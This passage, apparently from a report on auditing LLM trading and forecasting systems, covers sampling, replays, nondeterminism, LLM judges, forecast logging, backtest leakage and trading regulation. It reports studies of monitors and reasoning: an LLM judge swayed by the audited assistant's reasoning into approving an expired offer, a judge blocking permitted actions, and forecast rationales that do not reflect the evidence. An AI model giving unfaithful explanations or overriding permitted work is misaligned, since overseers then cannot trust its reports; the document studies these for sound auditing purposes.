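If 2% or more of the decisions were failures, a random sample of 150 would include a failure at least 95% of the time. An auditor who finds none can therefore report a 95% upper bound of about 2% on the failure rate. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same answer. Getting the bound below 0.5% takes a sample of about 598 decisions with no failures, roughly four times as many.

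A bound of 2% allows for up to about 240 failures among the 12,090 decisions. A single failure among the 150 sampled decisions would raise the bound to about 3.1%.

The bound also applies only to the quarter as a whole. A rule set version that was in force for 1% of the decisions would supply only one or two of the 150 sampled decisions, so an auditor who wants a conclusion about that version needs a separate sample from it. The auditor should draw decisions individually instead of reviewing a few whole days, because one fault can affect a whole day. It's also safer to choose the random numbers after the fund has sent its log's latest hash to an outsider, because the fund then can't alter the selected traces without detection.

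Random samples often miss rare events. If three of the 12,090 decisions were disastrous, a sample of 150 would have less than a 4% chance of including any of them. The auditor therefore also reviews every order above a set size, perhaps 4% of equity, along with every blocked order and every override. If the rules blocked thousands of orders, a random sample of those is enough. The auditor should report the results for these added cases separately, because they were chosen for being unusual and their failure rate is a poor guide to that of ordinary decisions.

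Some reviewers look only at trades that lost money, so they miss rule breaches that made money. Suppose a fund made 900 trades in a rising market, half of them profitable, and 36 broke a rule. Because prices were rising, 27 of the 36 made money. A reviewer who read all 450 losing trades would find only nine of the 36 breaches and report a rate of 2% instead of 4%. Knowing that a trade lost money can also make a sound reason look careless, so *AStockArena*'s annotators listed the key facts before they saw later prices.

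### Three replays

After reconstructing a decision, the auditor can replay it in three ways:

| Replay | What runs again | What comes from the log | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | The rule set version in force | Inputs and proposed order | Exact match |
| Pipeline with recorded outputs | All the fund's code | Inputs, model outputs, tool results and broker's responses | Exact match, apart from new times and identifiers |
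| Fresh call | The model | Prompt, inputs and settings | May differ |

The rules are ordinary code, so any mismatch in the rules-only replay is a finding. This includes mismatches under heavy load, because when Guntupalli ran 256 copies of a rule engine at once on the same document, they all produced the same output.

The pipeline replay also tests the code around the rules, including the parser that extracts the decision from the model's text. When Khatchadourian's parser couldn't find a permitted decision in the model's output, it recorded the last option on the list, "investigate" or "quarantine", and the saved records don't distinguish these defaults from decisions the model made. If the fund's parser recorded "hold" whenever it failed, an auditor could discover this by rerunning the parser on the raw output.

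This replay has to use a simulated broker, so that it can't send real orders, and start from the account's state before the decision. It also needs a rule for requests that have no recorded response. With recorded model outputs, the code should make exactly the same requests as before, so the simplest rule is to stop and report the difference.

A fresh call tests how the model responds to the same prompt now. It can't confirm or disprove what the model wrote at 14:03.

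### The fund's order under versions 6 and 7

Replaying D-0412 against both rule set versions gives:

| Proposed order | Result in the log | Version 6 (12% cap) | Version 7 (10% cap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 shares | BLOCK | ALLOW | BLOCK |
| 500 shares | ALLOW | ALLOW | ALLOW |

For the 1,000 shares, version 7 reproduces the recorded result and version 6 doesn't, so version 6 can't have produced the block. Another version, such as one with an 11% cap, still could have. The hash in the rule trace identifies the version that ran, and the replay confirms that this version gives the recorded result.

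The 500 shares would bring the holding to 9.5%, which both versions allow, so replaying that order can't show whether a server has out-of-date rules. This is another reason to include every blocked order, since orders near a limit are the ones that get different results under the two versions.

If the log had shown ALLOW for the 1,000 shares, the same replays would suggest that the server was still running version 6. If neither version reproduced the recorded result, the trace would probably be missing an input, or the server would have been running unapproved code.

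In the pipeline replay under version 7, the code turns the first recorded output into an order for 1,000 shares and blocks it. It then turns the second output into an order for 500, applies the recorded fills and ends with 1,900 shares. If the parser had misread "buy 500" as an order for 50, the rules-only replay would still match, because it starts from the order, but the pipeline replay would show where the 500 had become 50.

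The pipeline replay under version 6 can't continue beyond the first order. Version 6 allows that order, but the model produced the recorded second output in response to a block, so that output no longer applies. The auditor can conclude that version 6 would have let the fund reach 2,400 shares, but can't determine what the model would have done next.

Finally, suppose the auditor sends the original prompt to the model ten times, and it proposes 1,000 shares seven times, 500 twice and no purchase once. The original proposal of 1,000 shares was then fairly typical for those inputs. If none of the ten calls proposed 1,000 shares, that wouldn't show that the fund had forged its log, because a model that proposes 1,000 shares in 10% of calls will fail to do so in all ten about 35% of the time.

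### Why the model can answer differently at temperature zero

At temperature zero, an LLM always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of one), so the same prompt should give the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the variation to how computers round numbers and how servers group requests.

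Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three digits:

```
(1,230 + 4) + 4     1,234 rounds to 1,230, then 1,234 rounds to 1,230
1,230 + (4 + 4)     1,238 rounds to 1,240
```

The fund can send the same prompt twice and get different answers because other customers were busier the second time. The server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of this batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. Thinking Machines found that batching is the main cause of the differences, rather than the common explanation that a chip's many processors finish in an unpredictable order. Repeating the same multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave identical results. The fund's log can't record the batch size because the fund doesn't know it.

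The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Even a harmless difference like this can change the rest of the response, since each token depends on the ones before it.

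When Thinking Machines made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, a lightly optimised version of this method took 42 seconds to handle 1,000 requests, up from 26. A fund that runs a model on its own machines could accept that delay. It would also need to keep the same hardware and software, because a different chip or software version can still change the results.

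A fund that rents a model has less control over replays. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites Anthropic's September 2025 report that a software fault had caused random anomalies in Claude's output at certain batch sizes. Providers also retire models, and the fund can then no longer call them. A fund that uses a model with downloadable weights can keep a copy for the auditor.

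Recorded settings may be wrong. In Khatchadourian's early tests of Claude, the logs listed a temperature of zero, but the requests had omitted it, so Claude used the provider's default. The log should therefore contain the request as sent, not the intended settings.

### How much answers vary

Khatchadourian and Franco ran five models on three financial tasks: answering questions about banks' annual reports, writing client summaries in a fixed format, and writing database queries. They ran each model 16 times per task at each of two temperatures, or 480 runs in all. At temperature zero, they measured this consistency between outputs:

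| Model | Questions | Summaries | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56.3% | 87.5% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The two researchers conclude that small models suit regulated work and that GPT-OSS 120B doesn't. This goes further than their evidence. With 16 runs, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 100% extends down to 80.6%. Five models are also too few to separate the effect of size from differences in how providers run them, and Thinking Machines got identical answers from a 235-billion-parameter model. Both researchers work at IBM, which makes Granite, but this possible conflict of interest doesn't explain why Qwen scored equally well.

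A more useful result for builders is that the model isn't the only source of variation. Khatchadourian and Franco had found in earlier runs that setting the temperature to zero wasn't enough to make outputs repeatable, partly because the search step returned passages in a varying order. They fixed the order by sorting passages by score and breaking ties with set rules. The fund's harness could likewise keep its two news stories about X in the same order.

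Scores from studies that use different numbers of repeats are hard to compare, because each extra run is another chance for the answer to differ. Khatchadourian gives the example of a system that returns one answer 90% of the time and a different answer the other 10%. The chance that k runs all agree is 0.9^k + 0.1^k, which is 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight. In his study of 2,957 runs, some models had three runs per case and others had eight.

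Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, later tested two newer models on 100 synthetic cases about transaction alerts and faulty data, with three runs per case. He compared the final decisions, then the names of the tools the models had called, and then the tools with their inputs and results:

| Agreement on | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tools called, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
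| Tools, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

These figures cover 570 of the 600 runs, because ten runs lacked a valid record and he excluded every case with an incomplete set.

In one case, Sonnet called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and escalated the problem to a person each time. But in the first run, it worded one search differently and found no history. In the other two, it found an entry covering 50 earlier cases that people had escalated, which supported its decision.

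Not all of the variation matters. The comparison also counted differences in how Sonnet worded its reason for escalating. In about two-thirds of the cases where every run reached the same decision, the runs still differed in their tools, inputs or results. Investigating every such difference would leave an auditor little time for other work, so it makes sense to compare only the fields that could change the decision or its support.

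### What agreement shows

A model can give the same answer in every run under the same conditions and still be wrong. Khatchadourian gave a small Granite model a rule to escalate any difference of $10 or more between two accounts. In one case the difference was $20, but the model returned "investigate" in all three runs instead of escalating.

Agreement can also come from missing records. Khatchadourian took 48 runs in which the repeats agreed perfectly and deleted the first tool call from each record. The repeats still agreed perfectly, as they did when he deleted every call. Checking for the tools that each task required caught only half of the deletions, because the other tasks didn't require any. Comparing each record with a second one, made as each tool finished, caught every deletion.

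Nor does agreement show that an explanation is faithful, since a model can give the same false reason every time.

Disagreement between replays is mainly useful for showing where to look. If a model recommends buying in half the replays and holding in the other half, neither answer is necessarily a mistake, but a fund that bought shouldn't present the purchase as the only reasonable conclusion from the evidence.

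### Classifying and reporting the results

Each sampled decision can go into one of these groups:

- Complied: the records agree, the replays of the fund's code match, and the rules in force allowed whatever the fund did.
- Failed: the fund broke a rule, or its records contradict one another.
- Undecidable: the records can't settle it.

A correctly blocked order belongs in the first group, because the control worked. If a fresh call to the model gives a different answer, the auditor can note it, but that doesn't make the original decision a failure. The auditor should judge the model's stated reasons separately, since a permitted trade can have an ungrounded explanation.

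Undecidable cases have to stay in the total, because leaving them out would reward the fund for losing records. Suppose 150 random decisions include one failure and five undecidable cases. The upper bound on the failure rate is about 3.1% if all five complied and about 7.7% if they all failed. Reporting both figures shows how much the fund's poor records affect the bound.

The report should also give the population size, the number of missing runs, and the selection method, and list the replays the auditor couldn't perform. *DFAH-Bench* proposes a similar procedure, which accounts for every planned run before comparing any. Khatchadourian notes that nobody has tested its practical value or the cost of the reviews.

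### When an LLM can be the auditor

An LLM could read the explanations for all 12,090 decisions, which no person will do. Code, not the LLM, should check whether an order broke the 10% limit, because code can do that exactly. Rules that require reading, such as a requirement that a document support a claim, are harder to check.

Khatchadourian tested two automated judges on 108 invented banking situations, asking each judge about every situation three times. The judges were the LLM DeepSeek v4.1 Flash and Jev 1.13, a service that picks from fixed categories. In each situation, the evidence permitted an action, ruled it out, or was incomplete. When the evidence was incomplete, the correct response was to ask for a review.

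| | DeepSeek | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between repeated answers | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Answers that matched the rule | 82.6% | 54.5% |
| Situations judged wrongly all three times | 9 | 46 |
| Allowed despite missing evidence | 6 of 107 | 36 of 108 |
| Blocked although permitted | 0 of 106 | 40 of 107 |

Jev was more consistent but much less accurate, so an auditor who chose between the two by repeating questions and comparing the answers would have picked Jev. Some of the errors were between "block" and "review", which both stop the action, so the harm was smaller than the accuracy figures suggest.

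A judge can also be swayed by the reasoning of the system it judges. In another test, a banking assistant proposed a referral reward after the offer had expired. Jev approved it in 18 of 20 trials when it could read the assistant's reasoning, and in 1 of 20 when it couldn't. DeepSeek blocked it every time. This was one selected case, and removing the reasoning also shortened the text, which may have affected the result. Still, an LLM auditor should judge a trade from the inputs and rules alone before reading the trading model's explanation, since this precaution adds little work.

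Some cases may never reach the judge. When DeepSeek checked a banking assistant's actions during whole conversations, 98.2% of the answers it returned were valid decisions. But many requests exceeded a size limit, so it gave a valid decision on only 70.3% of the actions it should have checked. It missed the cases with the longest records, which may also be the most complicated.

An LLM is therefore better suited to choosing cases for people to read than to clearing them. It can miss real problems and report false ones, as when *LIVEMACE*'s LLM auditor reported real trades as fabricated. People should check what it flags, along with a random sample of what it passes. If it passes 11,000 explanations and a person finds no problem in a random sample of 150, up to about 2% of the 11,000, or some 220, could still have problems. Whoever runs the audit should fix the model version and prompt in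 advance and keep every output, so that someone else can check the LLM's work.

### Independence from the builders

An auditor who relies on the builders' tools can inherit their mistakes. Khatchadourian acknowledges this limit in his deletion test, where both records came from the same process, so a call missing from both would have gone unnoticed. An LLM auditor has the same weakness if it is the same model that made the trades.

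The auditor should choose the sample, get the fills directly from the broker, and run the replays on a machine the builders don't control. The builders can answer questions about how the system works, but they shouldn't classify the results.

For the most important rules, the auditor also needs a calculation that doesn't use the fund's code. If the code misapplied the policy by measuring the order instead of the holding, every replay would still match the log. An auditor with the written policy, the broker's statement and a spreadsheet would find that buying 1,000 shares takes the holding to 12%.

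## Keeping an auditable record of forecasts

An auditor can check within minutes whether an order broke the 10% limit, using the broker's statement and a spreadsheet. But a forecast about next June can't be scored until June, and even then the outcome rarely shows whether the forecast was good. If a model gives an event a 62% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been right, because events with a 62% chance fail to happen 38% of the time.

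A forecast does no harm until someone acts on it, for example by buying shares. An auditor therefore has to judge the forecasts over many questions and separately check that each action followed from the forecast on record at the time.

### What to fix beforehand

Suppose company X wants to take over company Z, and the fund holds 1,900 shares of X. Its rule is to buy another 100, which is all the 10% limit leaves room for at $50 a share, if the probability of approval is at least 0.60. Before the model runs, the fund records:

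| Item | Entry | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Question wording | Will the competition authority approve the takeover, with or without conditions, by 30 June 2027? | People argue later about whether a conditional approval counts |
| Resolution source | The authority's published decision | Two newspapers report different outcomes |
| Information cut-off | 09:00 on 1 December 2026 | A later rerun uses later news |
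| Model version | Exact model, prompt, settings and search provider | Nobody knows which system made the forecast |
| Aggregation rule | Median of five runs | Someone picks the run they like |
| Action threshold | Buy at 0.60 or above | Someone moves the threshold after seeing the forecast |

The fund can send a hash of this record, and later of the forecast, to an outside timestamping service to prove that both existed before the outcome.

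### When the text and the number disagree

Suppose the model outputs the text "approval by June is unlikely, because the authority has blocked two similar deals", but the recorded probability is 0.62. The system buys because its trading rule uses only the probability.

Code can catch this if the fund has defined its words in advance. For example, "unlikely" could mean below 0.40, "uncertain" 0.40 to 0.60, and "likely" above 0.60. The model puts one of these words in a separate field, and code compares it with the probability before the rule acts. Here the check fails and the system holds the purchase while someone looks for the cause:

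| Possible cause | What the log would show |
|---|---|
| The model gave the probability of the opposite event | "62% chance that the authority does not approve" in the raw output |
| The parser took the wrong number | A different final probability in the raw output |
| The text came from only one of the five runs | Runs of 0.35, 0.58, 0.62, 0.66 and 0.70, with the text from the first |
| Someone or something changed the number afterwards | A median below 0.40, then an adjustment |
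| The model contradicted itself | 0.62 for approval at every stage |

Forecasting systems often adjust a forecast after generating it. Metaculus' *FutureEval*, which describes the forecasting platform's tournaments for AI systems, reports that most winning systems combine several forecasts, recalibrate the result and keep it between a minimum and a maximum. Each of these steps can make the final number differ from the one in the written reasoning.

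If the model gave the probability of the opposite event, the forecast for approval is 0.38 and the fund doesn't buy. It logs the correction as a new entry and keeps the original. If the text came from an unusual run, the forecast remains 0.62 and the fund needs to replace the explanation. If the log doesn't show which of these happened, the fund shouldn't buy, because it no longer knows what its forecast was. If it has already bought the shares, the head of risk decides whether to keep them, and the log records the purchase as based on a disputed forecast.

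### The Brier score

The choice between 0.62 and 0.38 also affects how the forecast scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the authority doesn't approve the takeover:

```
Forecast 0.62     (0.62 − 0)²  =  0.3844
Forecast 0.50     (0.50 − 0)²  =  0.2500
Forecast 0.38     (0.38 − 0)²  =  0.1444
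```

If it does approve, the scores for 0.62 and 0.38 swap. Anyone who could choose the "real" forecast after the outcome would always get the better score, 0.1444, so the correction counts only if the fund logged it before the outcome.

A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting its actual probability estimate. If the true chance of approval is 0.38, a forecast of 0.38 scores 0.2356 on average and a forecast of 0.62 scores 0.2932, where lower is better.

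A score means little without a comparison, because some questions are harder than others. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) compared LLMs with prediction markets on 144 questions. The markets' initial prices scored 0.215, only slightly better than the 0.250 from always answering 0.50, and every LLM tested was less accurate than the market. If a market exists for a question, the fund should log the market price at the time of the forecast.

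Luck can also distort a whole set of scores. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster that bets on one candidate winning a presidential election and bases all its other political forecasts on that guess. It has a good chance of topping a ranking, but also of failing completely.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as it predicts, so that those it gives a 62% chance happen about 62% of the time. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested a small forecasting model that stated its confidence in each answer. Below 50%, its stated confidence was nearly accurate. But answers given with 93% confidence were right only 70% of the time, and those given with 75% confidence only 44% of the time. A fund with a 60% threshold for acting would have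 relied on the range where this model was overconfident.

Detecting such errors takes many forecasts. If a forecaster's 0.62 is accurate, the share of events that happen will fall in these ranges about 95% of the time:

| Forecasts at 0.62 | Share of events that happen |
|---|---|
| 20 | 41% to 83% |
| 100 | 52% to 72% |
| 1,000 | 59% to 65% |

With 20 forecasts, the fund could hardly tell whether a forecast of 0.62 corresponded to a true probability of 0.45 or 0.80. The ranges also assume that the events are independent. Ten forecasts about the same takeover give much less information than ten about different takeovers.

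Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If authorities approve 40% of takeovers by the deadline, a model that gives every takeover a 0.40 probability of approval by then is perfectly calibrated but can't help the fund choose between takeovers.

### Consistency checks

The fund can find some errors without waiting for outcomes, by asking related questions and checking that the answers fit together:

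| Check | Rule | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite | The two probabilities add up to 1 | 0.62 for approval, 0.62 for no approval |
| Paraphrase | The same question gets the same probability | 0.62, then 0.45 in other words |
| Consequence | If A implies B, B is at least as likely | 0.62 for approval by June, 0.55 by December |
| Condition | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.62 for approval, 0.50 for a price rise if approved, 0.40 for both |

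In the last example, the probability of both should be 0.31.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure a failure by how much someone could profit from it. A forecaster that gave 0.62 to both approval and no approval would pay $1.24 for two contracts of which exactly one pays $1. For a probability p and a probability q of the opposite, their measure is:

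```
V = −2 × ln( √(p × (1 − q)) + √((1 − p) × q) )

0.62 and 0.38     V = 0
0.50 and 0.60     V = 0.01, the threshold for a failure
0.62 and 0.62     V = 0.06
```

OpenAI's o1-mini failed the opposite check on 58% of pairs based on questions from forecasting platforms and 52% of those based on news articles. Newer models may do better, but *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) still describes incoherence as the norm, because systems ask an LLM about each event separately.

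Some checks also indicated which forecasters were accurate. On the platform questions, failures of the condition check correlated at 0.92 with the Brier score. The opposite check was less reliable, with correlations of 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on the news questions. Paleka and Sudhir's team tested only a few forecasters, and the correlation may exist partly because better models do better at both tasks.

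Forcing forecasts to be consistent didn't reliably make them more accurate. A forecaster that always answers 0.50 passes both the opposite and paraphrase checks, because its probabilities for an event and its opposite sum to 1 and its answer stays the same when a question is reworded. If a fund's model gave 0.62 to both approval and no approval, lowering both equally until they summed to 1 would produce 0.50, which neither answer supports. It makes more sense to read the two outputs and find out which question the model misunderstood.

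### Future information in backtests

Another way to avoid waiting is to run a backtest, in which a model forecasts past events as if it didn't know the outcomes. A fund might present a good backtest as evidence that its forecasts are reliable enough to trigger trades. But information from after the forecast date can reach the model through its training data or its searches. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) identifies both routes in financial backtests.

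Search engines' date filters don't keep later information out. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for about 390 past questions, limiting results to pages dated before each question opened. On Google, 71% of questions returned at least one page with major later information, and 41% returned at least one that revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. For a question about North Korean missile launches with a 2021 cut-off, one result was a database first published in 2017 but updated through 2023.

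On 93 of the questions, an LLM's Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that leaked strongly. The same LLM judged which pages leaked, so it could have misread a page the same way when rating it and when forecasting from it. However, its ratings mostly agreed with people's on a sample of 134 pages.

Tao and colleagues avoided date filters by saving the results from four search services every two days while the questions were open. When they reran the searches after the outcomes were known, the results nearly revealed the answer for up to 92% of questions. An auditor who replays a forecast therefore has to use the saved results. Changing the search service also changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between models. The fund's record includes the search provider for this reason.

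Leakage through training is harder to detect. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that even partial memory of an outcome can greatly improve a forecast's score. Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would forecast 0.62 for an event that didn't happen, but partial memory moves its forecast halfway to zero, to 0.31. Its Brier score then falls by 75%, from 0.3844 to 0.0961.

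Researchers usually look for leakage by comparing a model's scores before and after its training cut-off. Zhang and Stadie found that four of five leading models appeared to have leaked even on questions that resolved after their cut-offs. They explain that training data is legitimately more informative about periods close to the cut-off, so scores decline with time even without leakage. Steady scores also don't prove that a backtest is free of leakage.

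Comparing against forecasts archived in real time works better. Using that method, Zhang and Stadie found that GPT-5.5's advantage jumped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cut-off, though only 60 questions fell before it. The fund's own log of live forecasts could serve as a similar reference.

The wording of a question can also reveal its answer. Paleka and Goel's team give the example of a 2025 backtest that asks, as if in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so any answer already known in 2025 must be no.

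### Whether the reasons match the forecasts

A rationale can be consistent with the forecast probability without explaining it. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of forecasting tournaments, found a pattern labeled "Forecast and Rationale Align" in nearly all rationales. If that also holds for the fund's model, a rationale that describes an event as "unlikely" when the forecast is 0.62 is unusual enough to investigate.

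Sarfati and colleagues tested whether the reasoning reflected the evidence behind the forecast by removing one news article at a time from the model's prompt. In 107 (23%) of the 460 cases where this moved the probability by more than five points, the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. The reasoning reflected false evidence more reliably. When the researchers inserted a misleading article, the model adopted the claim and cited the article on 81.2% of questions, and adopted the claim without acknowledging it on only 2.5%.

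The researchers also had a larger version of the model answer without any reasoning. Its answer matched its usual one on 67% of test questions, and its confidence was nearly the same. So the written reasoning often seems to come after the model has effectively settled on a forecast. The researchers work at two companies, one of which made the model. These models are small, so the rates may not apply to leading ones.

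Keyword searches of written rationales can't establish what influenced a forecast. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) labelled 1,456 rationales for football forecasts by topic, such as injuries or betting odds, and warns that a label doesn't show that the topic influenced the forecast.

### How a public tournament keeps its records

Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems, or "bots", forecast real events. Its rules cover several items in the fund's record. Under the 2024 rules, a forecast counted only if the bot also posted its reasons. The reasons stayed hidden from competitors until the question closed, then became public. Each question was open for 24 hours, and only the forecast in place at the end counted, so a bot's maker couldn't choose afterwards which forecast to count.

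Makers could improve their bots during the tournament, but not after previewing a forecast on an open question, because that would let a person influence the result. Prize winners had to describe any significant updates. Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* also requires makers to let its staff inspect their code.

These records let outsiders compare each bot's explanation with its numerical forecast. Outsiders may not be able to rerun the forecast, though, because bot makers may share a description instead of code. Metaculus didn't score the explanations in 2024, so a poor one didn't lower a bot's score.

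Metaculus publishes the prompt it gives its own bots. The bots must state the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer before they write a line with the probability.

Evidence about accuracy also builds up slowly. In the spring 2026 tournament, a team of top bots scored 1.25 points worse than a team of professional forecasters on 99 questions. The 95% confidence interval ran from 4.87 points worse to 2.37 points better, so the whole tournament did not provide enough evidence to establish which team was more accurate.

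### Zillow Offers

Zillow, a US property website, bought, renovated and resold homes through a business called Zillow Offers. The price it could afford to pay for a home depended on a forecast of the resale price. In October 2021 it stopped making new offers for the rest of the year, citing a renovation backlog and "operational capacity constraints", according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). About two weeks later it announced it was closing the business.

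The explanation had changed too. Michigan Public (2021) quotes chief executive Rich Barton as blaming "unpredictability in forecasting home prices". The evidence supports some claims better than others:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032 | Established by company figures |
| It wrote down its homes by about $304 million | Established by company results |
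| A labour shortage caused the October pause | Company's explanation, which the press questioned |
| Unpredictable prices made the business too risky | Company's explanation |
| Staff raised offers above the model's prices | Not established by these figures |

Zillow Group (2021) attributed the write-down to buying homes for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected another $240 million to $265 million in losses in the fourth quarter. Fortune (2021) reports a third-quarter charge of $540 million, which may combine the write-down with the low end of those expected losses.

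The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) treats the labour shortage as an excuse for having overpaid. Both explanations could be partly true, since Zillow also reported that a shortage of resale capacity delayed some sales, and delayed homes sell under different market conditions from those in the forecast.

The write-down can't show whether the model was wrong or people had adjusted its prices. An invented home shows what would. Suppose the model forecasts a resale price of $400,000, and a rule subtracts $30,000 for costs to give an offer of $370,000. A manager raises the offer by $20,000 to win more purchases. The company buys at $390,000, spends the $30,000, and sells for $380,000:

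```
Total loss           390,000 + 30,000 − 380,000  =  $40,000
Forecast error       400,000 − 380,000           =  $20,000
Manager's increase   390,000 − 370,000           =  $20,000
```

If the company had saved only the purchase and sale prices, the whole loss could look like a forecasting error. To separate the causes of the loss, it needs the original forecast with its date and model version, each adjustment with its reason and the person or code version that made it, the final offer, the actual costs, and the purchase and sale dates.

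Even with these records, dividing the loss is not quite simple, because the owner might have refused $370,000. In that case, the company would have lost nothing without the manager's increase. Owners are also more likely to accept an offer that is too high, so a company whose model is right on average across all homes can still overpay for the ones it buys. An auditor who sees only the purchases, and not the refused offers, would blame the model's forecasts for a loss that came partly from which owners accepted.

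## Meeting legal duties and establishing who is responsible

Records like these can show what a forecast or trade was based on, but not which laws applied or who had to obey them. The fund chose its own 10% cap, so an order that breaks it is mainly a matter between the fund and its investors. But the law generally imposes a similar cap on EU funds sold to the public, limiting shares in any one company to 10% of a fund's assets.

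Most binding rules on automated trading apply to brokers, exchanges and investment firms, not to funds that trade through a broker. Supervisors also publish guidance, which describes what they expect but usually leaves a firm free to meet the underlying rule in another way.

### Controls before the trade

The main US rule is Rule 15c3-5, adopted in the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). It applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that give customers access. Their controls must be reasonably designed to stop orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, have an obviously wrong price or size, or duplicate another order. With a narrow exception for customers that are also brokers, the broker must control these checks itself, so it can't rely on the fund's code.

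To show that it complied, a broker needs a written description of its controls, the limits in force at the time and the results of its reviews. Its chief executive must certify the controls every year. *Market Access Rule*, from the US broker regulator FINRA, describes periodic testing as the basis for that certification. SEC staff have also published *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which are explicitly not rules.

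A broker's check is little evidence that an order meets the fund's own limits. The broker doesn't apply the fund's 10% cap, so it would probably have accepted the $50,000 order for X if the fund had enough cash.

The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, known as RTS 6, applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. MiFID II, the directive behind it, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer determines details such as an order's timing, price or quantity with little or no human intervention, so an LLM that chooses the quantity counts. A fund that trades through a broker is generally outside these rules, but a fund that is itself a member of an exchange must follow the main ones.

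RTS 6 requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. Real-time alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. Firms must also compare their own trading logs with the records of their brokers and trading venues, a check that catches missing or invented fills.

### Order records and clocks

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a US database that tracks orders for listed shares and options from receipt, through any routing or changes, to execution or cancellation. Exchanges and brokers report to it, and brokers must do so by 8 a.m. Eastern time on the next trading day. For the fund's decision D-0412, the broker would report the order for 500 shares and its two fills, but the CAT would not include the blocked proposal for 1,000 shares.

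The EU's RTS 24 requires trading venues to keep order data, including which person or algorithm within a member firm made the investment decision. The related rules on transaction reports require a firm to give each algorithm an identifier unique to its code or trading strategy. These rules predate LLM trading and don't settle whether a new prompt creates a new algorithm. A firm that hashes its prompt together with its own rules can at least show which combination produced an order.

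Clock tolerances depend on the type of trading:

| Activity | Largest permitted clock error |
|---|---|
| US brokers, electronic orders | 50 milliseconds |
| US brokers, manual orders | 1 second |
| EU exchange members, high-frequency trading | 0.1 milliseconds |
| EU exchange members, most other automated trading | 1 millisecond |
| EU exchange members, trading by voice | 1 second |

The EU figures come from RTS 25. In 2025 the European Commission moved the clock rules to Delegated Regulation 2025/1155, so a firm should confirm its category in that regulation. The clock in the earlier example, which runs five seconds fast, would have 100 times the error that the US allows for electronic orders.

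### Keeping records that nobody can quietly change

How long a record must survive depends on who holds it:

| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| US broker's daily record of trades | 6 years |
| US broker's order tickets | 3 years |
| US registered investment adviser's order records | 5 years |
| EU investment firm's order and transaction data | 5 years |

SEC Rule 17a-4 governs brokers' records. Before the SEC amended it in 2022, brokers had to keep electronic records in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. They can now use a system with an audit trail instead. The trail must record every change and deletion, when it was made and, where applicable, who made it, and the system must be able to recreate the original record.

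A hash chain alone doesn't meet this standard because it can show that a record was changed but can't restore the original. The firm also needs to keep the earlier contents where the person who changed the record can't delete them.

The rule doesn't mention an LLM's reasoning. Text that a broker sends to a customer is clearly a business communication that the broker must keep, but it is less clear whether reasoning that stays inside the system counts as one.

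If a registered adviser managed the fund, the more relevant US rule would be the SEC's Rule 204-2, which requires the adviser to keep a memorandum of each order identifying who recommended the transaction and who placed it. When an LLM proposes an order and code sends it, it is not obvious whom to name in either role. The adviser could name the employee responsible for the system and record the model separately, which would be more accurate than listing a trader who never saw the order.

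### Testing and change control

RTS 6 has the most detailed binding rules on testing. Besides the stress tests and change records described earlier, it requires firms to assess and validate their trading systems every year. The risk management function writes the validation report, internal audit examines it and senior management approves it. In February 2026 ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, issued a non-binding briefing on how supervisors should apply these rules.

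For banks, the best-known US guidance on models was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued in 2011. US banking regulators replaced it in April 2026 with SR 26-2, which excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope. A bank can therefore apply the new guidance to a numerical model that scores shares, but cannot treat it as a standard for an LLM that proposes trades.

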